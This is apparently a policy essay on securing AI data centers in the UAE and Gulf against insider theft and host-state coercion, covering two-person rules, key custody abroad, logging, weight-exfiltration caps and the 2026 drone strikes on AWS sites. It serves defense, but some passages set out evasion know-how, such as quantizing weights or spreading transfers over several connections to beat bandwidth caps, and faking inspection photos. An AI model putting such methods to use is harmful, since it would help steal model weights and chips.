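The partner is most useful when checking things directly instead of accepting the technician's account. Reading the error log, checking the spare and inspecting the slots might take 20 minutes of a two-hour repair, so an operator short of staff could require the partner only for those checks. Between checks, the technician would be alone with an open server, with time to swap a drive or hide something that a quick inspection would miss. An interposer has to stay in place while the server runs, so the final inspection should still find it.

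The rule must also cover servers outside the hall, including new ones waiting in crates. If two people guard an open machine on the server floor but one person repairs it overnight in a workshop, an insider will report faults that require workshop repair to avoid the second person.

### How often two compromised technicians would meet

Suppose a large site has 300 technicians, six of whom secretly serve the host state, and the operator randomly draws 90 pairs to work each day. The 300 technicians can form 44,850 different pairs, and the six can form 15 among themselves, so the chance that both members of a given pair serve the host state is 15 in 44,850, or about 1 in 3,000.

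Ninety pairs a day add up to 32,850 pairings a year, and on average about 11 of those will put two of the six together. The chance of a year without any such pairing is well under 1 in 10,000.

The two-person rule still reduces the host's opportunities by a factor of about 60. If single technicians did the same 90 jobs a day, one of the six would work alone 657 times a year. The reduction matters more if the host wants to smuggle out chips one at a time, which takes many opportunities, than if it wants to extract an attestation key, which may take only one.

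Keeping the same pairs all year doesn't change the average number of days on which two compromised people work together. There would be 150 fixed pairs, with about a 5% chance that one of them consists of two compromised people, who would then work together on about 219 days. Random pairing makes a few such days each year almost certain, while fixed pairing will probably lead to none but could lead to hundreds.

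Now suppose half the staff are locals, including the six, and the other half are outsiders whom the host state can't easily reach, such as Americans who fly in for four weeks at a time. Each outsider has a 0.1% chance of serving the host, and every pair has one person from each half.

| Arrangement | Average number a year |
|---|---|
| One technician per job | 657 jobs with a compromised technician alone |
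| Random pairs | 11 pairings of two compromised people |
| One local and one outsider, 0.1% of outsiders compromised | 1.3 |
| One local and one outsider, 1% of outsiders compromised | 13 |

The average of 1.3 bad pairings a year is a little misleading, because about 86% of such sites would have no compromised outsider and so no bad pairings. A site with one compromised outsider would have about nine a year.

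The 0.1% is also a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At 1%, mixed pairs meet 13 times a year. Pairing the same people at random would be worse, at about 18. An outsider who has lived in Abu Dhabi for ten years should probably count as local for this purpose, whatever passport they hold.

### When one service picks both people

All these figures depend on the assumption that the two partners' loyalties are independent. That is roughly right for employees who steal for themselves, but it fails when one intelligence service can choose whom to approach.

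Suppose the site uses fixed pairs, and the service tries to recruit the partner of each of the six technicians who already work for it. If it succeeds 20% of the time, it will have 1.2 complete pairs on average. They would work about 263 pair-days a year, compared with the 11 expected by chance. A manager who writes the roster could help the service even more by putting two agents on the same shift whenever it asks.

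The host state can also pressure technicians without recruiting them. A court can send both technicians the same secret order, and an official can delay both their work permits in the same week. If only one technician received the order, the other might notice something odd and call headquarters, but if both received it, headquarters has no witness on site.

Conspirators tend to know each other. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, sold encryption keys to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. He recruited his brother, his son and a close friend who also handled the Navy's keys. According to *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* (Schneier, 2013), the Navy afterwards put its key material under two-person control. That would have made Walker's early thefts harder, but it might not have stopped him and his friend if they had served on the same ship.

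A two-person rule may work even if both people are agents, because intelligence services usually keep their agents from learning about each other so that one arrest doesn't expose the rest. Both may do an honest repair because each thinks the other is watching. Trying to recruit a second person also increases the service's risk of being reported. If each person it approaches independently has a 30% chance of telling the employer, approaching two people raises the chance of a report from 30% to 51%. A secret court order mostly removes this protection because it forbids the report.

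### The NSA after Snowden

The best-documented trial of the two-person rule in data centers took place at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, had copied about 1.5 million documents by May 2013, according to a later Pentagon audit. The Washington Times (2013) reported, based on testimony by NSA director Keith Alexander, that more than 1,000 technicians, most of them contractors, had the same kind of access.

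Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* reports that Alexander proposed requiring two people "with comparable levels of authority and experience" to be present before anyone could access highly sensitive data. By July he described locked server rooms that only a two-person team could enter, with some 15,000 sites still to fix. Security expert Bruce Schneier called the measure "effective, if expensive" and easy for the NSA to introduce while it worked out what else to do.

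The NSA adopted 40 security measures and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34 of them. The Department of Defense Inspector General then examined seven of the measures and reported in August 2016 that the agency had only partially implemented two-person access to its data centers and machine rooms, and had no guidance on who should hold the keys. Inspectors found unlocked server racks and equipment at three of the four sites they visited, including the large data center in Utah.

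The published version of the audit is heavily redacted, as FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) noted, so outsiders can't tell how often someone was alone in a server room. An unlocked rack inside a room that people must enter in pairs is also less serious than an unlocked room. But the audit found that the NSA had trouble with simpler tasks. The agency had set out to reduce the number of people with privileged access but couldn't show how many it had started with, because it no longer had the spreadsheet. It made only some of those people reapply, and the number kept rising afterwards.

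In 2018, the NSA's inspector general published an unclassified report for the first time. It found that the agency still had not properly implemented two-person access controls in its data centers and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2019) listed the same finding among its significant outstanding recommendations, and it appears again in the office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021). The nearly identical wording may reflect a recommendation that stayed open rather than new violations each time. Even so, the agency had not closed it eight years after Snowden's leaks. The 2021 report also found that a separate program for directing surveillance lacked the staff to carry out its two-person checks consistently.

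The NSA replied to the 2016 audit that there were "no silver bullets" and that its layers of defense together had significantly reduced the risk. That may well be true, and no public case shows a spy exploiting the gaps in the rule. But the rule covered only part of the insider risk. In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contract linguist for the NSA in Georgia, printed a classified report and mailed it to a news outlet, which required neither access to a server room nor an administrator's password.

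Snowden's case suggests another weakness. A 2014 NSA memo to Congress said a civilian colleague had typed his own password at Snowden's computer, where Snowden captured it. Snowden has denied tricking colleagues out of their passwords. Either way, dual approval offers no protection if one person can enter both approvals. Requiring a physical security key or a fingerprint would make that harder.

The NSA had vetted staff, American police and a director who badly wanted the two-person rule to work. An operator in the Gulf would have fewer of these advantages, but it would also have far fewer rooms to bring under the rule.

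### Lessons from nuclear security

US nuclear weapons crews work under a stricter version of the rule. Nobody may be alone in a "no-lone zone" around a weapon or its critical parts. Both people must have passed a reliability screening and must know enough about the task to recognize a wrong step. To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers have to turn switches that are too far apart for one person to reach both at once, and a crew in another launch center normally has to agree.

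A missile launch takes minutes and follows a script, but a server repair can take hours and the technician may have to improvise. This gives a dishonest technician many more chances to do something a partner won't question. An operator could still place the two controls far apart, as missile launch systems do, with one in Abu Dhabi and the other in Seattle.

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the nuclear security scholars Bunn and Sagan collected mistakes that organizations had made with insiders. They found that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Two of their lessons apply directly to pairs of technicians: managers shouldn't assume that insiders never conspire or that staff follow the rules.

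Figures on conspiracy vary with what the researcher counts, but they don't support treating it as extremely rare. In one database that Bunn and Sagan mention, conspiracies made up roughly a tenth of insider crimes. In a 2022 survey of workplace fraud by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, more than half of the cases involved two or more people, sometimes including outsiders. Both sources cover only detected crimes, and neither measures the chance that a state could recruit a particular pair of technicians.

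An operator that mixes its pairs carefully can still be vulnerable if it lets staff trade shifts, as the murder of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, illustrates. After the army stormed the Golden Temple, the Sikhs' holiest shrine, in June 1984, her security chiefs worried about her Sikh bodyguards. By most accounts, they decided that Sikh guards near her should serve alongside non-Sikhs. On October 31, two Sikh guards got themselves posted close together and killed her as she walked past. One had swapped a shift, and the other had claimed a stomach complaint that required a post near a toilet.

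### Boredom, friendship and the price of a partner

The partner has to watch someone else work, and people do this badly. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. A repair can also take two hours, and a partner may go years without seeing anything wrong.

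Hospitals have some of the best data on whether people follow such rules. In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses at an Australian children's hospital, where a second nurse had to check many medicines. The nurses checked together more than 90% of the time, but the second nurse checked independently, without hearing the answer from the first, in only about 1% of cases. The researchers found no clear link between the required checks and fewer errors. A data center technician who says "memory's in, looks fine" and holds out the tablet for a signature is also asking for a check that isn't independent.

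Partners also become friends, which can make them reluctant to report each other. In 2014 the US Air Force found that roughly half of the missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or knew about the cheating. They had all passed the reliability screening and were used to working in pairs. For a long time hardly anyone reported a colleague, though none of them was spying.

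Staff also take shortcuts with locks, often because they rely on the building's entry controls. DatacenterDynamics reported that Pentagon inspectors visiting data centers used for missile defense found an unlocked server rack with a sign saying it must stay locked. One manager hadn't known the racks had to be locked and thought it was enough to limit who could enter the building.

The staff time a two-person rule requires depends on how often technicians open servers. If they make ten two-hour repairs a day, their partners would spend 7,300 hours a year, about the work of four people. Three repairs a day would require little more than one extra person, and 50 would require about 20.

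Pairing technicians for everything they do costs much more. The rough estimate for a 200-megawatt site had 12 server technicians on duty around the clock. Doubling that number on every shift would take another 58 people, or about $3.5 million a year at $60,000 for each local employee. If the added technicians were all Americans at $270,000 each, the cost would be nearly $16 million a year.

The operator of a site full of expensive chips can afford either figure, but someone will still notice that 12 people appear to be doing nothing. A reader of Schneier's blog predicted in 2013 that supervisors would split up the pairs to get twice as much done, or that one administrator would work while the other was "playing with their phone". An operator is more likely to keep a rule that covers only opening servers, releasing keys and discarding parts.

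### Choosing the partner

The cheapest improvement is to make pairs unpredictable. Software that headquarters runs from abroad could draw the pairs and announce them at the start of each shift, with a new draw whenever someone calls in sick or wants to swap. NIST also recommends rotating these duties to make collusion less likely. Technicians then have no regular partners for the host's intelligence service to recruit, and a local manager can't put two agents together. Two agents will still be paired by chance over a year, but they will have little time to prepare, which makes it harder to bring a device into the hall that day.

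An operator could also pair people from different employers, such as one from its own staff and one from the landlord's. The partners would have different managers, separate records and, in the Gulf, usually different visa sponsors. This works well against a thief who sells chips or a Chinese officer who has bribed someone in one of the companies. It works less well against the host state, which can pressure both employers. At a Khazna site, where Sheikh Tahnoun controls the landlord, an American operator might be giving the host access to a repair that its own staff could have done alone.

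Requiring approval from an engineer outside the host state reduces the risk more than pairing two local technicians. The police in Abu Dhabi can't detain an engineer in Seattle, and a secret order to two local technicians doesn't bind that engineer. The engineer also shouldn't have parents living in the UAE, where the authorities could pressure them. Reviewing ten repairs a day at 30 minutes each would take about one person's working day, and a small team could cover several sites around the clock.

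The engineer can refuse to return a server to service or to release the key to the weights, but can't stop anyone from carrying a chip to a truck. The engineer also depends on cameras and photographs that local staff control. Two technicians could send a picture of a clean server with the same model of memory board and keep the altered server out of view. To make that harder, the engineer could ask for a live view, choose which slot to see, and make up a number on the spot for a technician to hold up.

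If random local pairs do the repairs and a remote engineer approves each server's return to service, two compromised technicians will still be paired about 11 times a year. If the engineer has a 0.1% chance of also serving the host state, all three would be compromised about once in 90 years. But the technicians could also fool an honest engineer. If they tried every time they were paired and it worked half the time, they would succeed five or six times a year. An operator would therefore gain more from better cameras and a more skeptical engineer than from vetting the engineer again.

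## Limiting what local staff can reach, and responding when pressure comes

An operator in Abu Dhabi can protect its local staff by removing abilities that a host intelligence service would want to use and making sure the service knows they are gone. Some shops do something similar when they post a notice on the door saying that staff can't open the safe. The notice protects the cashier as well as the money, because a robber gains nothing by threatening someone who can't comply.

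### Keys and passwords kept abroad

Encryption keys are the most useful thing to move out of the host country. If the key to a model's weights is in Ireland or the United States, a server in Abu Dhabi has to request it each time it loads the model, and whoever holds the key can refuse. Warehouse and disposal workers then handle only unreadable drives, and local managers and lawyers can truthfully tell a judge that they have no key to hand over. Server technicians still work next to running machines, and the key and decrypted weights in those machines' memory are exposed unless confidential computing protects them.

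Cloud companies don't always arrange things this way. AWS's standard key service keeps a customer's keys in the region where the customer created them, so a key for a server in the UAE is normally stored in the UAE. AWS also lets customers keep keys on their own equipment elsewhere, but that equipment has to respond to each request within 250 milliseconds. A round trip between Abu Dhabi and Seattle can use up most of that time, so a customer might prefer to keep the keys in Europe. A developer that needs the key only when a server loads a model could build its own system and accept slower responses.

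The operator can also keep every administrator account outside the host country, so that a technician's tablet shows only which machine to open and which part to replace. If the connection to the remote administrators fails, nobody on site can fix the software. Companies often prepare for this by keeping the password to an emergency account in a safe at the site. The host country's intelligence service would want that password more than any other, so an operator worried about the host should go without the emergency account and accept a longer outage.

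### Locking out the operator's own engineers

Keeping administrator passwords in Seattle doesn't help much if an administrator there has parents in the UAE, because someone could pressure the administrator through them. AWS tried to remove this weakness with Nitro, the design it has used for its cloud servers since 2017. Separate circuit boards manage each server, and AWS says none of its employees can log in to the server or read a customer's memory. Administrators can send only a fixed set of commands, such as starting or stopping a customer's machine.

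NCC Group, a British security company, reviewed the design in 2023 at AWS's request and found no gap that would undermine these claims. The review covered the architecture and the commands available to administrators, but did not test what a hostile technician could do with a few hours of physical access to an open server. AWS also writes Nitro's software and could change it in an update.

Apple lets outsiders check more of its equivalent, Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. It publishes the servers' software for researchers to inspect, and iPhones won't send data to a server that runs anything else. When Apple announced the system in 2024, it also described how it checks the hardware. Staff photograph each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server, and several teams check it again when it reaches the data center, with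 an outside observer monitoring the process. The server then gets the certificate that phones look for.

An AI developer could demand the same inspection for servers in the Gulf. This would make it harder for warehouse workers to tamper with new machines, but a technician who later opens one for a repair would still be a risk.

### Sealed racks and destroyed parts

Microsoft once ran a data center that nobody could enter. In 2018 it lowered a steel cylinder with 864 servers to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, for two years. Six of 855 servers failed, compared with eight of 135 in a similar group on land. Microsoft thought the failure rate was lower mainly because the cylinder contained dry nitrogen and nobody was there to bump into things.

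AI servers break more often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the GPUs would have a fault each year, although a restart fixes some faults.

Suppose a site has 72,000 chips in 1,000 sealed racks, and a crew removes a whole rack once four of its chips have failed. If 1% of the chips fail each year, a rack would last more than five years on average, about as long as an operator would want to keep it. If 9% fail each year, a rack would last about seven months, and the crew would swap more than four a day. Each rack costs millions of dollars and weighs over a ton. The removed racks would have to go to a repair shop, and if the shop were in Abu Dhabi, its technicians would again be alone with open servers.

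Sealed racks keep technicians and cleaners away from the circuit boards and make it harder to steal a single chip, but transport workers then handle whole racks of mostly working chips. Brookings points out that standalone Nvidia H100 and H200 chips are portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal.

Even if the operator records a failed chip's serial number and films its destruction, someone could label a different chip with that number and destroy it instead. Reading the chip's built-in identity electronically just before destruction would expose the switch, but this works only if the chip still responds. If it is completely dead, the operator has to rely on the label and the video.

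### Copying logs as they are written

Door readers, cameras and servers can send a copy of each record abroad within seconds. The software can also number the entries and add a short code to each one, calculated from the entry's contents and the previous code. If someone changes or deletes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. Guards, badge-system staff, analysts and managers can then no longer rewrite old records, though any of them can still make a false entry.

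The operator has to treat a silent connection as an alarm, because otherwise an insider can unplug the line to get an hour without records. The equipment should also number its log entries, store them during an outage and send them afterwards, so that the operator can spot any gap in the sequence.

An Emirati ministry may refuse to let records of its own work leave the country. The operator might then have complete copies abroad only for the part of the site that serves other customers.

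### The lapsed American rules on weights

The lapsed data center guidelines from BIS covered several of these measures, and a developer could still write them into its contract with a data center.

Their strictest terms protected the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Outside a list of close partner countries, which did not include the UAE, an approved company could store such weights only in a facility owned or operated by a company from one of those countries. Microsoft could have qualified in Abu Dhabi, but G42 could not have qualified in a building it both owned and ran.

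The weights had to be on dedicated devices that no other organization used and that held no one else's data. This stops a customer from renting space on the same machine and attacking the model from there. It also leaves fewer machines to guard, but makes it easier for local staff to learn which ones hold the model.

Each connection to the weights had its own limit on outgoing data. If that limit would still let someone extract the weights within six months, the connection could accept only a narrow set of requests, such as questions to the model, and the operator had to secure it against copying.

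The time needed to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the permitted rate. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters has 16 trillion bits. At 5 megabits per second, enough to send customers about 100,000 words a second, copying it would take 3.2 million seconds, or 37 days. The table shows how low the permitted rate would have to be for a copy to take six months.

| Model | Size | Cap for a six-month copy | Answers possible under that cap |
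|---|---|---|---|
| 229 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 115 gigabytes | 58 kilobits per second | 1,200 words a second |
| 397 billion parameters, 8 bits each | 400 gigabytes | 200 kilobits per second | 4,000 words a second |
| 1 trillion parameters, 16 bits each | 2 terabytes | 1 megabit per second | 20,000 words a second |

A busy site would need to send far more than this, so the requirement for narrow requests would have applied to most of its useful connections.

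A thief could take the trillion-parameter model in less than six months. Rounding its weights from 16 bits to 4 would lose some quality but cut the transfer to about six and a half weeks at 1 megabit per second. The cap applied to each connection separately, so ten connections at that rate could carry out the full 16-bit model in under three weeks. An operator should therefore also limit the building's total outbound rate.

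Legitimate traffic slows a thief by using up bandwidth. If customers' answers already use 4.8 of the 5 megabits per second allowed, a thief who doesn't want to disrupt them has 0.2 megabits per second left and needs about two and a half years to finish.

The guidelines were less specific about the building. Operators needed hardware and software that could detect and defeat tampering, and the server area could not have windows. They also needed either a round-the-clock patrol or perimeter alarms with a 15-minute response. Patrols and alarms are a reasonable defense against someone climbing a fence, but they do little against a technician with a valid badge.

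On seizure, BIS required only "procedures in place to address and prevent seizure of chips," without explaining whether it meant seizure by burglars, creditors or the host government. Guards can stop a burglar, but company procedures can't stop the Emirati police from taking chips, so a realistic plan would cover whom to call, which keys to withdraw and how to account for the missing chips.

### What monitoring can notice

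In its 2020 guide on insider threats, which BIS told operators to follow, CISA recommends forming a team from departments such as security, personnel and legal to collect warning signs, assess them and decide what to do. It emphasizes the role of colleagues, who may notice debts, anger or sudden secrecy before any software detects them. It also advises organizations to help troubled employees early, before they do anything punishable.

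Software is better at spotting repetition. At the site with 72,000 chips, if 1% fail each year and 60 server technicians share the repairs equally, each would report about 12 failed chips a year. A technician who also stole one good chip a month by calling it faulty would report about 24. Only about one honest technician in 700 would reach that number by chance, so the operator would have good reason to test that technician's discarded chips.

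The same analysis would reveal nothing about a technician who fits one interposer during one ordinary repair.

Operators can also hire testers to try to get into the building, as the BIS guidelines required. A good tester would check the lock on the back door and also try the cooling contractor's story on the manager. But local police have to know about the test. In 2019, sheriff's deputies in Iowa arrested two testers inside a courthouse, even though the state's court administration had hired them to break in, and prosecutors took months to drop the charges. In Abu Dhabi, testers without permission could face an espionage charge, but if the authorities know the date in advance, they can warn any agents they have inside.

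Inventory checks work best when the site can't choose the inspector or which racks get checked. BIS wanted a count of chips at each facility every February and August, including those lost to damage, failure or resale. It also required an annual security certificate from an accredited assessor and could audit records and buildings itself.

An inspector can check for missing chips by examining a random sample. If 720 of the 72,000 chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 72 are missing, the chance falls to 26%. These odds don't apply if the local manager chooses the sample, because the manager may pick only chips that are known to be there.

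The host state can still influence who inspects, because inspectors need visas. In September 2023 Iran withdrew permission for several of the UN nuclear agency's most experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group that worked there. The UAE could likewise bar an auditor known for asking to see inside the crates.

### Whether monitoring finds coerced employees

No public study appears to show how often monitoring catches employees who act under threat. In a 2017 study for the Pentagon, Katherine Herbig examined 209 Americans involved in espionage since 1947 and found that coercion was one of the rarer motives. But foreign intelligence services could not arrest most of these people at home, so the study is weak evidence about technicians in Abu Dhabi.

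Monitoring has a mixed record even against insiders who weren't coerced. Twitter reportedly learned about Ali Alzabarah from Western intelligence officials, although he had allegedly looked up thousands of accounts. Google's systems detected Linwei Ding uploading files only in December 2023, long after he had started. The logs had not stopped the copying, though they helped convict him.

The Google executive in Moscow is the clearest coercion case in the industry. Google found out quickly enough to move her to a hotel, presumably because she told someone. An employee under threat often does one ordinary task for an improper reason. Monitoring software records the task but not the reason, which only the employee can explain. I would therefore spend money on making it safe to report pressure before buying more monitoring.

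### How an employee can ask for help

Staff should report pressure to someone outside the host state, because the local security manager may be under the same pressure. Calling a foreign phone number could expose the caller if the host state can see who calls it. The operator could instead give every employee and contractor a private 20-minute call with a security officer abroad four times a year, so that a frightened technician's call would look like everyone else's. For 300 people, the calls would take 400 hours a year, less than a quarter of one full-time job. Training trips abroad would allow safer conversations in person.

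Employees also need to know what happens after they report. If a technician reports an approach and then loses access and later the job, colleagues will keep quiet the next time. An operator could promise to keep paying anyone who reports an approach, and to forgive a first small favor if the employee reports it promptly. Forgiving the favor would take away much of the recruiter's power to blackmail someone over one copied file.

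A duress signal lets staff raise an alarm when they have no time to call. Banks and alarm companies have long used a second code that seems to work normally but sends a silent alarm. A door reader could open for a technician's duress PIN and alert a center abroad, but not the on-site control room. The center couldn't overpower the police, but it could withhold keys from the servers behind that door.

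But if the servers stop at once, the officer standing beside the technician will guess why. The operator could disguise the shutdown by interrupting a few servers at random every day for inspection, so that technicians and officials are used to servers that don't start.

Sometimes an employee under pressure has to leave the country. Google reportedly moved most of its staff out of Russia in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. An operator in the Gulf could arrange jobs elsewhere for its employees, and visas for them, their spouses and their children, before anyone needs them. Moving people to the United States would be difficult. The usual visa for transfers within a company requires a year's employment with that company or a related one, in a job that is managerial or needs specialized knowledge. A guard employed by a contractor would meet neither requirement.

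Moving also helps Emiratis less, because their parents and siblings stay behind. Emirati authorities can impose a travel ban, so an employee who waits until the police are openly interested may be unable to leave.

### Whether local law allows a warning

An employee who tells headquarters about a stranger's offer of money probably breaks no law. Reporting the offer becomes riskier if the employee learns that the stranger was an intelligence officer, because Emirati criminal law punishes disclosing defense secrets and appears to define them broadly enough to include some economic and industrial information. A manager under a secret court order can legally say even less.

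Some companies have tried to warn people of secret orders by dropping a regular statement that they had received none. Apple's first transparency report, in 2013, stated that the company had never received an order under a particular section of the USA Patriot Act, and later reports left that sentence out. A site manager could similarly confirm every week that no secret order has arrived, and stop after receiving one. Courts have hardly tested the idea, and an Emirati judge might treat a missing confirmation as a disclosure, leaving the manager in prison while lawyers argued the case.

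Automatic logs avoid much of this problem. If a door opens at 3 a.m. and its reader sends a record to headquarters in Seattle, as it does every night, nobody on site has disclosed anything. Headquarters won't know why the door opened but can withhold the keys until someone explains. The operator should set this up before any order arrives, since changing the system afterwards could look like obstruction.

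### Data embassies and the people in them

Governments can use a data embassy to protect data they keep in another country. Estonia signed a treaty with Luxembourg in 2017 that gives Estonia's data there, and the premises housing it, protections modeled on those of an embassy. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that it is "a big ask" to run sensitive work on another country's territory and tell the host it can't look. He expects a simpler emergency arrangement to come first. No Gulf state has a data embassy abroad yet, though the UAE has shown interest.

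Under a 2018 Bahraini decree, data that a foreign customer keeps in a Bahraini data center can fall under the law of the customer's own country. This could help the customer fight a Bahraini order for its files, but it doesn't protect a technician from pressure by Bahraini police.

The Estonian treaty, too, is mainly about rooms, equipment and information. A full embassy wouldn't necessarily protect local staff either. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, embassy workers who are citizens or permanent residents of the host state generally have only the immunity the host chooses to give them. Any who hold diplomatic rank also have a narrow protection under the convention.

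Consulates have even weaker protection. In 2017 Turkish police arrested Metin Topuz, a Turkish citizen who had worked at the US consulate in Istanbul for decades, including with American drug investigators. The United States suspended most visa services in Turkey for nearly three months. In 2020 a court sentenced Topuz to more than eight years in prison for aiding a terrorist organization, though American officials said there was no credible evidence for the charge. The US government couldn't free its own employee in an allied country, so an Indian technician working for a cloud company shouldn't expect better protection.

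The US and UAE governments could agree on terms for staff, such as prompt notice to the operator when an employee is arrested, a right to leave with close relatives, and a promise not to order individual employees to bypass security. They have not published any such terms. A written promise would at least make a violation a matter between governments, whereas a technician's complaint alone might never reach that level.

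### When police bring an order

Suppose Emirati police arrive at the data center with an order to open it. The operator should already have told its guards to let them in. A guard who refuses could go to prison and would delay the police by a few minutes at most. The operator should also have told guards to ask for a copy of the order, call the site's lawyer and headquarters if that is lawful, and stay out of the way.

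Headquarters can then withdraw the keys, stop customers' work, move it elsewhere and call the US embassy. It should assume that an officer is listening when anyone still on site speaks. If the manager calls to say everything is fine and asks for the keys back, headquarters has to refuse, and everyone in Abu Dhabi should know that beforehand.

Even if technical limits stop the manager from complying, the police can hold the manager hostage, as Russia in effect did with Google's executive, and executives in California could still give in. The company needs to decide in advance who may release keys after an arrest, and it could require approval from people who don't manage the business in the UAE.

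### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

War can remove the staff without any order from the host country. AWS first said that "objects" had hit one of its three availability zones in the UAE on March 1, 2026, causing sparks and a fire. An availability zone is one or more data centers meant to keep working when another zone fails. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain.

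The fire department cut power to the first building, including its generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AWS said that recovery also depended on local authorities and on whether its operators could work safely. Emirati emergency services had good reason to take control of the building's power, and nobody has suggested that they misused their access. But a host state could use a fire alarm as a pretext to enter a data center, and the staff would find it normal to let firefighters in.

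Amazon told all its corporate employees in the Middle East to work remotely, and Nvidia closed its Dubai office, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia, Amazon temporarily shut Dubai offices, dozens of Google employees stranded*. Dozens of Google employees were stranded after a sales conference because airspace had closed, though most of those affected lived in the region. The closure would also have stopped an American crew working four weeks on and four weeks off from changing shifts, since the half on site couldn't have flown out and their replacements couldn't have flown in.

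Much less is known about the people who worked in the data centers. Mint's *Amazon cloud facilities in UAE and Bahrain hit by drone strikes* describes an Amazon memo that mentioned no employee safety problems at that point, but Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026) reports that AWS did not disclose whether anyone had been injured. AWS does not appear to have published how many technicians and guards were inside, whether it evacuated them, or who could enter the damaged halls afterwards. Advice to work from home is little use to technicians who replace power supplies, because they have to be on site.

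Channels TV's *Iran Vows To Target US Tech Firms If More Leaders Are Killed* (2026) reports that on March 31 Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, told their employees to leave their workplaces immediately "to preserve their lives," and warned people living within a kilometer. Security guards and technicians could reasonably have stayed home after that. If that leaves too few people for two-person checks, the operator should suspend repairs rather than the checks.

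A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. By then Amazon had reportedly told teams in an internal memo to give both regions low priority and keep only what customers needed in order to move out, according to Republic World's *Amazon Confirms Damage to AWS Centres in Dubai, Bahrain in 'Internal Memo'*. In July Iran made an unconfirmed claim that it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

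Chips are easier to steal from a damaged building, because a worker can list a stolen chip as burned and the cameras and door readers may have no power. The operator would need a crew from elsewhere to collect the remains and match them to the inventory, but problems with flights and insurance may delay the crew for months.

On September 15 AWS said that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone. Most customers had already moved, using backups or data they could still reach. *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (The National, 2026) reports that AWS had "exhausted every option" for the rest in Bahrain. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones. Any security logs stored only in the lost zones are presumably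 gone too, which is another reason to copy logs abroad as they are written.

### What remote erasure can protect

When Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the staff were still shredding documents. Iranians spent years piecing the strips together and published the results. If a data center's data is encrypted, the operator can prevent this kind of recovery by deleting the key remotely.

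A delete command works only if it reaches the server. Police who cut the network cable first could keep a machine running with readable weights in its memory. The operator can prevent this by giving each server permission to run for, say, ten minutes at a time. A server that can't renew its permission, because the cable was cut or for any other reason, deletes its key, clears its memory and shuts down. Any connection failure longer than ten minutes therefore also stops the service, so this method suits servers that hold a valuable model better than those that hold a hospital's records.

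An erasure timer controlled from abroad is also safer for the staff than an emergency button. If the local manager pressed a button as the police came in, prosecutors could charge the manager with destroying evidence. With the timer, the manager can neither start the erasure nor prevent it.

| What is at risk | What withdrawing the keys does | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on drives | Makes them unreadable | Recall a copy that someone has already decrypted |
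| Weights in memory | Clears them when the permission runs out | Help if someone has disabled the timer |
| Customers' data | Keeps the host from reading it | Bring it back if there is no other copy |
| Logs | Keeps the host from reading encrypted ones | Replace a missing foreign copy |
| Chips | Stops the operator's own software | Stop the host from installing other software |
| Staff | Removes one reason to threaten them | Free someone the police already hold |

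Developers can erase weights abroad without losing them because they have copies at home. Some of Amazon's customers in Bahrain had no other copy of their data, so an automatic deletion would have done them the same damage as the drones did. The operator therefore has to treat customers' data separately from weights and make sure that the data has a backup, with its key, in another country.

Chips can't be erased, and Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch and shouldn't have one. A government that seized them could probably use them. It would have trouble getting spare parts and support, but it could run models for some time before that mattered.

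If the operator gets the building back, it must check the servers for added devices before turning them on. At a site with 1,000 racks, each with 18 removable server trays, that would mean opening 18,000 trays. At ten minutes each, 20 inspectors would need about four weeks. The developer should withhold each server's key until an inspector has looked inside that server.
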